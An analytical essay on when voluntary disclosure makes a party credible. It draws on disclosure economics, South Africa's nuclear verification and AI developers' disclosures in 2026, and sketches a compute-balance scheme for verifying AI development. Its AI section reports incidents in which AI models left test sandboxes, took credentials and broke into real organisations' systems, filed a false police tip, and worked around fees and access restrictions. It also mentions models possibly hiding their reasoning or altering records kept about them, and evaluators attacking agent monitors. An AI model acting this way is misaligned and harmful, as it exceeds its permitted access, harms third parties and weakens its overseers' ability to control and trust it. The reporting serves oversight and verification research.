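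Five cases are too few to isolate a cause. South Africa had all of these advantages to some degree and North Korea had none, so comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered. The other three cases differ in too many ways, including how close each country had come to building a bomb and how much it had left to hide.

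## When disclosing more than the law requires makes a state credible

Five countries are too few to show why other governments believed some disclosures and rejected others. Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. A government that says it has declared all its uranium is like the seller, and the IAEA and other governments are like the buyer. The main difference is that a government may lose far more than a seller by disclosing information, a danger that political scientists have examined separately.

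### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples afterwards and can hold the seller to a guarantee.

A seller with a full box of 100 apples will say so on the label to get the best price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also does better by saying so, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to zero. If a seller promises "at least six apples", the buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Every seller therefore reveals the true number without any law requiring it.

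Voluntary disclosure works only if the buyer can easily check the claim and knows that the seller has the information. Grossman contrasts a doctor who names his medical school with one who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to check. A government's promise to be transparent is closer to the second doctor's claim, while a dated log of the uranium that went into a plant is closer to the name of a medical school, because others can check it.

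*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything that matters. But Milgrom noted that the buyer must be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts. In safeguards terms, checking the facts establishes correctness, and checking that statement establishes completeness. The theory therefore assumes that the buyer can establish completeness, which was the hardest task for the IAEA in South Africa.

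### Why an honest state may stay silent

Disclosure can be expensive. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and proving the number costs the seller the price of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples will stay silent. Buyers will pay for ten apples, the average in an unlabelled box, and a seller with 20 would earn the same amount after paying for proof. If proof costs twice as much, the cut-off rises to 40. Robert Verrecchia proved the general result in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises it and adds Verrecchia's later finding that more precise information lowers the cut-off, because withholding it does more harm.

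Silence is also hard to interpret if the seller may have nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news and cannot prove it.

In the apple example, suppose that only half of the sellers know what is in their boxes, that buyers cannot tell which half, and that proof is again free. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 41 apples will keep quiet, and buyers will correctly judge that a silent seller is about 71 per cent likely not to know. Buyers will therefore pay every silent seller for about 41 apples, including a seller who knows they have only five.

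Most members of the NPT have never had a weapons programme to announce. When South Africa joined in July 1991 and said nothing about its past, its silence alone did not distinguish it from them. Its declaration of its highly enriched uranium that October made the difference largely apparent, at least to the inspectors.

*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) describes how, if investors learn bad news independently, managers may release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, which also reveals that they had been withholding it. De Klerk's speech fits this well. His critics feared a hidden stock of bomb material, and he could tell them about six weapons that no longer existed, but only by exposing his government's earlier concealment.

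Voluntary disclosure can still be useful when outsiders have other sources of information. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a firm and its investors and finds that public information can lead managers to disclose more. The leaks and inspections of 1992 probably led South Africa to disclose more too, although a model of share prices cannot establish this.

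Punishing concealment may encourage less disclosure than one would expect. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that sellers often disclose less when they face higher damages for withholding information. Buyers receive the damages, so they are willing to pay more when the seller is silent. Governments deceived about a neighbour's uranium receive no such compensation, so this result does not carry over directly. But punishment can still discourage a late confession, because the confession proves the earlier offence.

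### Costly signals

A government can also try to make its word believable by accepting a loss now or risking one later. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls the first sinking costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, and the second tying hands, which means leaders will suffer politically if they later break their word. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

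South Africa incurred a small sunk cost by filling its test shafts while inspectors watched. It also tied its hands by inviting inspectors to go anywhere, because refusing a later request would have looked like an admission that it was hiding something. Giving up the weapons was its greatest sacrifice, but this did nothing for its credibility at the time because no outsider knew about it.

Disclosure makes a state more credible when it is riskier for a dishonest government than for an honest one. Opening a plant's records carries little risk for a government whose records are true, but it is dangerous for one that has diverted uranium. Even an expensive ceremony proves very little, because it costs both governments the same. Grossman used the same logic for products whose quality nobody can check directly. A seller can guarantee them against breakdown, and a seller of bad products would expect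 to pay out more often.

But costly signals can mislead. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money but also improves a country's chances if war comes. Bluffing became possible once he included both effects in one model. Openness can also have side benefits, such as trade and diplomatic acceptance, so a state with a small hidden reserve might open nearly all its sites and accept some risk of discovery.

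### When openness helps an enemy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines the risk of disclosure that matters most to governments. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns the layout of the base. An arms control deal therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains a large military advantage.

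For a deal without inspectors, their condition for deterring a cheat is, in slightly simplified notation:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides gain together by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that one side can offer the other for complying. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off the cheating side would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left-hand side is the reward the cheating side can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

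Admitting inspectors makes cheating easier to detect and therefore less attractive. But it may also improve the other side's prospects in a war and tempt it to break the deal and attack. If no level of access deters cheating without tempting the other side to attack, there will be no deal, even though both sides would prefer one.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms talks between the world wars. France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would have revealed how weak its own forces were. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which each navy could count through ordinary spying. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. If they are right, outsiders who took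 the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons applied Grossman's inference where his assumptions did not hold.

Disclosure posed little security risk to South Africa by 1993. The Cuban troops had left Angola, the weapons were gone, and nobody was planning an invasion. The government kept inspectors away from its aircraft and missiles, where it still had conventional military secrets to protect. Disclosure would have been much riskier during the 1980s, because the whole deterrent strategy depended on uncertainty.

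### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much an offer of access should change an observer's mind. The numbers here are invented and are not estimates for South Africa or any other country.

Suppose an observer thinks it 70 per cent likely that a state's declaration is complete. A state with a complete declaration offers open access with probability 0.9, and a state that is hiding material does so with probability 0.2. If the state makes the offer:

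P(complete | offer) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 91 per cent

Inspectors then carry out a search that would find hidden material half the time, and they find nothing:

P(complete | offer, nothing found) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 95 per cent

If the state makes no offer:

P(complete | no offer) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 23 per cent

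In this example, the offer adds more credibility than the search, but only because states that are hiding something rarely make it. The table shows the results under other assumptions, and its two middle columns assume that the search finds nothing.

| Probability of offering access | Belief after an offer | After a search with a 50% chance of finding hidden material | After a search with a 90% chance | Belief after no offer |
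|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 0.9, hiding 0.2 | 91% | 95% | 99% | 23% |
| Honest 0.9, hiding 0.8 | 72% | 84% | 96% | 54% |
| Honest 0.5, hiding 0.2 | 85% | 92% | 98% | 59% |
| Both 1.0, because the law requires access | 70% | 82% | 96% | – |

In the second row, hiding states have learned that the offer makes a good impression, so they make it too. The offer is then almost no evidence of honesty, and the observer has to rely on the search. In the third row, half of the honest states stay closed because they have other secrets or fear an attack. Silence then lowers the observer's belief only from 70 to 59 per cent. Verrecchia's costs and Coe and Vaynman's security problem both have this effect.

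The last row shows why voluntary disclosure can help an honest state be believed. If every state must grant access, granting it does not set an honest state apart, and the same search leaves the observer 82 per cent confident that the state is honest, instead of 95 per cent. But a legal duty catches more cheats. With a 50 per cent search, inspectors would find hidden material in 15 per cent of all cases under the duty and in only 3 per cent under the voluntary system, because most states hiding material would never let them in.

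The example is too simple. A state that hides material and still invites inspectors probably expects them to miss it, so their chance of finding it may be well below average. Repeating a search also adds no evidence if each search would miss the same material.

### South Africa's promise and its records

South Africa's offer of openness in 1992 was weak evidence because the government making it was still concealing the weapons programme. The IAEA recorded the stated policy of transparency in the same report as the cover stories about Vastrap and Building 5000. North Korea made a similar offer in May 1992 and later kept inspectors out of the two places that mattered. Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest that the 0.2 in the example is too low.

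South Africa also shows that the categories "honest" and "hiding" are too crude. As far as anyone knows, its uranium declaration was nearly complete while its account of its past was false. Observers would have been wrong to take the offer as a sign of general candour, and probably wrong to take the cover stories as proof of hidden uranium. The offer did not convince American officials, who still had serious doubts in early 1993.

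The plant records were much better evidence because they could have proved the AEC wrong. They met Grossman's requirement that the buyer be able to check the claim, though by Stumpf's count, comparing the operating records with declared output took 21 months.

Real checks are also less clear-cut than a search that either finds something or does not. The IAEA's first balances showed U-235 missing, which should have lowered its confidence only slightly, because badly measured tails could produce such a gap at an honest plant. Suppose such a gap appears at half of honest plants and 90 per cent of cheating ones. An observer who was 91 per cent confident that a plant was honest would be about 85 per cent confident after seeing a gap. Better records are valuable partly because they make gaps less likely at honest plants, so a gap becomes stronger evidence of cheating.

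The promise still gave inspectors a way to ask for the records, and when they found the first set insufficient, the AEC would have had trouble explaining why it was refusing to provide more. Stumpf concluded that "full openness and transparency" makes it considerably easier for a former weapon state to become credible. South Africa's experience supports his view that openness helps, but not that it has to be full, since the inspectors made much of their progress on the uranium while he and his colleagues were still hiding what it had been for.

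### Conditions for credible openness

Voluntary transparency is most convincing when outsiders can check what the state discloses, preferably against evidence that it does not control or that it produced before it had a motive to deceive them. South Africa's old logs dated from before it had such a motive. Less of the evidence was outside its control, because the capacity calculation and the U-235 balance both relied on the AEC's records, but foreign laboratories provided some by dating the paper and ink.

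Outsiders also need to know roughly what a full account would contain. South Africa's declaration of its highly enriched uranium gave inspectors a total to check, but they had nothing comparable for the programme's history or foreign purchases. A state can volunteer thousands of pages on such subjects and still leave outsiders unable to tell what is missing.

Opening up must also be much safer for an honest state than for a dishonest one. This usually requires that no enemy is waiting to exploit the access. It also helps if the state can prove its case without revealing unrelated secrets. Daley (2026) calls this property "filterability" in *Proving the Negative*, an article on monitoring advanced AI. South Africa and the IAEA achieved a fair amount of it by keeping the weapon designs separate from the HEU audit.

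Finally, more evidence will not help a state whose audience has already decided what to believe. Milgrom's model has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom dismissed this equilibrium because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. Governments sometimes do, as the United States and Britain did with the inspectors' nuclear findings in Iraq in 2003.

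Even a fair-minded audience has to decide how much doubt it can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on the science of detecting explosions. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. When the IAEA used the words "reasonable to conclude", it was also judging how much doubt was acceptable, and most governments were willing to share that judgement.

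Of these conditions, checkable evidence matters more than a friendly audience. Old records and a definite total can eventually persuade a suspicious audience, as South Africa's did, but without such evidence even a friendly audience has only the state's word. Danger from an enemy may stop an honest state from opening up at all, however good its evidence.

### Selective openness

The main objection to voluntary transparency is that the state chooses what to reveal. In Milgrom's paper, if a buyer can take in only some of a salesman's facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Inspectors with a few weeks and thousands of documents are in a similar position to the buyer. South Africa's openness about its centrifuge and laser work in 1992 may have made its cover stories easier to believe.

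The buyer in Milgrom's model is not fooled by selective disclosure, because he assumes that unreported facts are no better than the worst he has heard. Inspectors can be equally sceptical and treat openness about centrifuges as evidence only about centrifuges. But scepticism does not protect them if the state also chooses the test.

Suppose an observer is 70 per cent confident that a state is honest, as before, and will accept its declaration at 90 per cent. A state that can design its own inspection, but must do so before anyone knows whether it is hiding anything, could choose one that every honest state and about 26 per cent of hiding states would pass. Passing would then raise the observer's confidence to exactly 90 per cent, so the observer would accept the hiding states that pass, even if it understood the design perfectly.

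The best safeguard against selective disclosure is to let inspectors choose what they examine. In South Africa, they chose some of the locations and checked the enrichment plant's records partly at random, so the Atomic Energy Corporation could not know in advance which pages they would check. A U-235 balance covering the plant's whole life also makes it harder to mislead inspectors by showing only the favourable years, because uranium missing from one year should appear as a gap in the total.

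This reply is strong for the uranium but weaker for everything else. Inspectors had agreed not to pursue foreign suppliers or delivery systems, and they could not use a material balance to find what they were missing there. Unlike the cover stories, these exclusions did not mislead them. A state that wants to be believed can reasonably keep some things secret, but it should say which ones and, where possible, why.

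## Voluntary disclosure by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers promised openness before any law required it. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would have outsiders test their systems before release and would publish what those systems could and could not do. Nobody could fine them for breaking that promise. The European Union, California and New York have since made parts of the promise compulsory, so a developer's disclosure there is now voluntary only where it goes beyond what the law requires.

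### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each new model, and they normally have outside evaluators test the model. They must report an incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Most of this information goes only to the regulator.

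California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

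The narrow definition of such an incident covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. It usually excludes a model breaking into a stranger's computer if nobody is injured.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in early 2026, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

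Neither state requires an outside audit. California requires developers to explain how far they used outside evaluators, and it forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. South Africa's safeguards agreement set the same period for keeping uranium records.

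None of these laws requires a company to let a private evaluator read its internal research data or to tell the public about an incident that did little harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did both in 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work. That staffing comes to about 140 person-days, more than four times Kelley's estimate of the time the IAEA spent on South Africa's weapons themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge.

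Anthropic gave METR measurements from training, figures on computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

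Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

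The public case rests largely on an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used this index to estimate a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

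Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that the unreleased models also made a difference, raising the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Without them, a reader could have argued that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The redacted evidence might not have settled the argument, since METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. But sceptical readers cannot weigh those interpretations themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR, much as outsiders had to trust the IAEA when it withheld South Africa's HEU figures.

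METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

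The number mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

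This was much milder than South Africa's cover stories of 1992. The published sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company itself gave METR the document that revealed the difference. But the public version left out the company's view that it might already have passed two, which anyone worried about the threshold most needed to know.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic may have raised the subject because securities law lets investors sue any company over a misleading prospectus, whether or not it develops AI.

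Anthropic also had some reason to welcome the finding, since a company that is selling shares may not mind an independent body reporting that its products are improving twice as fast as before. METR's result is therefore weaker evidence of candour than a finding that could only have hurt the company.

In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little risk. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of contrary reports supported it. It expected Anthropic to revise the text. Checks on South Africa's initial report likewise led to corrections without overturning the result.

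The terms of these reviews have changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the newer terms, six METR staff have access like an employee's and the company cannot veto their conclusions. Yet METR's November assessment, which involved far more access, lost most of its best evidence to redaction. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because evaluators with little access see little confidential information that would need to be removed.

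### Incidents that outsiders had not noticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

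According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to contact had not noticed anything.

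SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report any of this, since nobody was hurt. The European code may have required a report to the AI Office, depending on whether the incidents counted as serious breaches under EU rules, and ordinary laws on computer intrusion may also have applied. Anthropic's account mentions no regulator. No AI law required it to tell the public. OpenAI's announcement clearly prompted the search, but Anthropic could have kept its findings quiet for a long time, so the disclosure is stronger evidence of its candour than admitting something already in the newspapers would have been. It withheld the victims' names and nearly all the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the models did. It promised to publish one transcript with light redactions and was discussing full access with METR.

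In August, while assembling transcripts to give METR the access it had promised, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no further case of "similar or worse severity".

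Less than three weeks after publishing that result, it found a milder one. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. During this work, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. The police website treated the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

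| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three break-ins | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation it could not yet reach | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning. The other nine days are harder to excuse, because it had notified the victims of the July break-ins within three days of finding them. Anthropic also briefed the White House and may have wanted to finish reviewing the other cases first, but neither required it to delay warning the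 police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and other cases, such as models working around a fee or an access restriction to get data. Some of the cases involved American government websites. The report does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police did not remain anonymous, because CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried their account while Anthropic's report was still only planned. Telling the affected party therefore creates a check on the developer, because that party can publish its own account.

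Government testers can provide a similar check. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and had its own transcripts, so Anthropic did not control what became public. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) eleven weeks later, on the same day as an independent report.

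Anthropic admitted some faults that no victim or tester could have seen. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide what it is really doing. It also reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks. These admissions were persuasive for the same reason as Libya's surrender of weapon drawings that no intelligence agency knew about.

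Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report for revealing much that Anthropic "did not have to disclose", but on the condition that the company had not silently omitted the worst. A series of true and embarrassing admissions makes a hidden scandal less likely, but a company could also choose to admit only problems that would not seriously damage it.

### Rivals, auditors and the White House Accord

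In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results that August. No law required this, and the companies presented it as an experiment in cooperation. Competitors have the skill to test each other's claims and some motive to find fault. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than expected. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

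Each company lifted some of its usual safeguards for the other's testers, but neither opened its training records or its unreleased models. Other researchers could repeat much of the work because the models were already on sale. The exchange provided good evidence about those products but almost none about either company's internal work. A developer would also be less willing to show its research data to a rival than to any other outsider.

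Independent evaluators can see more than a developer publishes. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might act against its wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works. A developer has less control over the result than over a written report, because it cannot easily prepare for an attack it has not thought of. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Later in the year, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, these tests found new weaknesses at both companies.

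On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called the agreement "morally binding"; no court will enforce the pledge. The accord came after a summer of incidents and after warnings from the industry's own leaders.

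Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published eleven days before the Accord, acknowledges that no standards yet existed for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Without them, a company could keep the pledge with an audit that reveals very little. Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while admitting that pooled or government money would be better.

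Payment from a developer matters less if the evaluator has plenty of other income and is free to publish unfavorable findings. METR avoids the problem by relying on donors. But Anthropic chose METR, as de Klerk chose the auditor of South Africa's dismantling. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, worked for an agency that South Africa could not dismiss.

A more forceful proposal, from the journalist Kelsey Piper, is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should see METR's full report. A subpoena would take the decision about access away from the company, but it would also give the most sensitive evidence to politicians and their staff, few of whom could judge it and some of whom might leak it. A permanent inspectorate with technical staff and a duty of secrecy would be better suited, but would take longer to set up.

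### Reasons to stay silent

Anthropic most plausibly redacted parts of METR's assessment to protect trade secrets. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as commercially sensitive and adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the removed material might speed up other developers. Withholding that material serves public safety if one thinks the race is already too fast, but it serves Anthropic's commercial interests equally well. Outsiders have the same difficulty separating motives when they consider why South Africa shredded its weapon papers.

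Confidential access is meant to overcome this, but it gives the evaluator secrets worth stealing. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds training data from several rival companies would be a much more attractive target. The IAEA's treatment of its South African files shows that even a careful institution can fail to look after evidence.

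Legal liability also discourages disclosure. An AI safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Philadelphia publicly rebuked Anthropic over a tip that had gone to spam. A company that never searches its old transcripts has no such incidents to report and gets no rebuke. As in Dye's model, where managers may have no news to disclose, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had no incidents or never looked for them. California partly protects developers by exempting incident reports from its public-records law, but this does not help a developer that tells the public directly.

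Rivals also benefit from a developer's disclosures without sharing the consequences. Anthropic used the published details of OpenAI's incident to build simulations for testing its own models, and thanked OpenAI for them, while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. Anthropic urged other companies to search their records as it had done, but it could not require them to.

One company's disclosure can also push its competitors to disclose. After OpenAI spoke, a competitor that kept quiet about similar incidents in its own records risked a worse scandal later, and Anthropic started its review within two days. Still, it would be unwise to rely on this effect. Only a reporting duty that covers break-ins without injuries would put silent companies under the same pressure as candid ones.

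### Where the comparison with South Africa holds

METR entered Anthropic by agreement, as the IAEA entered the Circle, and if the company had refused, METR would have had no board to which it could report a violation. In both cases the inspected party put some subjects off limits. METR could at least say that it had lost important evidence and describe roughly what kind, whereas the IAEA's 1993 report did not mention the agreement to avoid the subject of foreign suppliers.

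Pressure also explains much of the timing in both cases. De Klerk spoke when the ANC was about to gain access to his officials, and Anthropic searched its files after OpenAI's admission. But South Africa's leaders knew what they were hiding, while Anthropic apparently did not know about its incidents until it looked, so its main failure was in detection. Because an honest developer can make an incomplete declaration, its good faith is weaker evidence of completeness than that of a government that knows how many bombs it has built.

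The largest difference is that South Africa had stopped producing HEU, so inspectors could spend years verifying a fixed quantity. METR was measuring how fast a company was working that kept training new models during the assessment. METR's review of the August report covered models from July and did not appear until November. Such an assessment goes out of date within months, so a developer has to keep granting access, and it can stop doing so when the results become inconvenient.

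South Africa had also given up its nuclear weapons, so it no longer needed its bomb designs and could burn them. An AI developer depends on its training methods for its livelihood, and they become more valuable as its models improve. Outsiders can also learn little from the disclosures of a company that is still competing about whether it would ever stop developing AI. South Africa's records supported a claim that it had disarmed, while Anthropic's support claims about how fast its AI development is moving and what has gone wrong.

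Inspectors could check South Africa's HEU against the uranium fed into the plant. METR had no comparable total to check against, though computing power might one day allow a similar account of AI training. Transcripts are the closest thing developers have to the plant's old logs, but they are less reliable in one respect, because an AI system, unlike uranium, might be able to alter the records kept about it. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, and METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could begin to cover up evidence of their misconduct.

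Released models are easier to check than bombs because many people can test them. Researchers who doubt a company's published safety results can run their own tests, and the British institute ran its own without relying on Anthropic's account. Outsiders can't freely test unreleased models, which are usually the most capable, and METR needed special permission to study them.

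## Whether a state could prove its record of AI development complete

METR had no total to check Anthropic's account against, but a government trying to prove its country's record complete might be able to supply one. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories can make these chips, and each chip can do a limited number of calculations a second. If inspectors knew how many chips a country had and what each had been used for, they could work out how much computing capacity could have gone to an undeclared project.

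The government would have to give inspectors a list of the country's AI chips and their locations, the operating records of every large data centre, and enough access to code, data and models to confirm that the records describe real work. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI too, so some of these data centres would be among the most secret places in the country.

### A balance for computing power

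An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, such as to answer a user's question. Both require vast numbers of additions and multiplications, which engineers count as floating-point operations (FLOP). A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 of them a second at its peak, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. Its utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves.

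These quantities give a balance much like the one for U-235:

chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation = training + inference + experiments + unexplained remainder

The left-hand side takes the place of the uranium fed into the plant. The state declares the first three items on the right, and the remainder corresponds to material unaccounted for. If a country's 100,000 chips ran all year at 40 per cent utilisation, they would do:

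100,000 × 10^15 × 3.16 × 10^7 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

The table divides this total using invented figures.

| Item | Operations in the year | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.26 × 10^27 | Count the chips, meter their power and estimate utilisation |
| Declared training | 4 × 10^26 | Repeat parts of each run from saved copies of the model |
| Declared inference | 5 × 10^26 | Repeat a sample of the requests |
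| Declared experiments | 3 × 10^26 | Compare job logs with staff accounts and saved results |
| Unexplained remainder | 6 × 10^25 | Investigate |

The remainder is only 5 per cent of the total, but it is six times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk. All the chips together could reach the threshold in less than three days.

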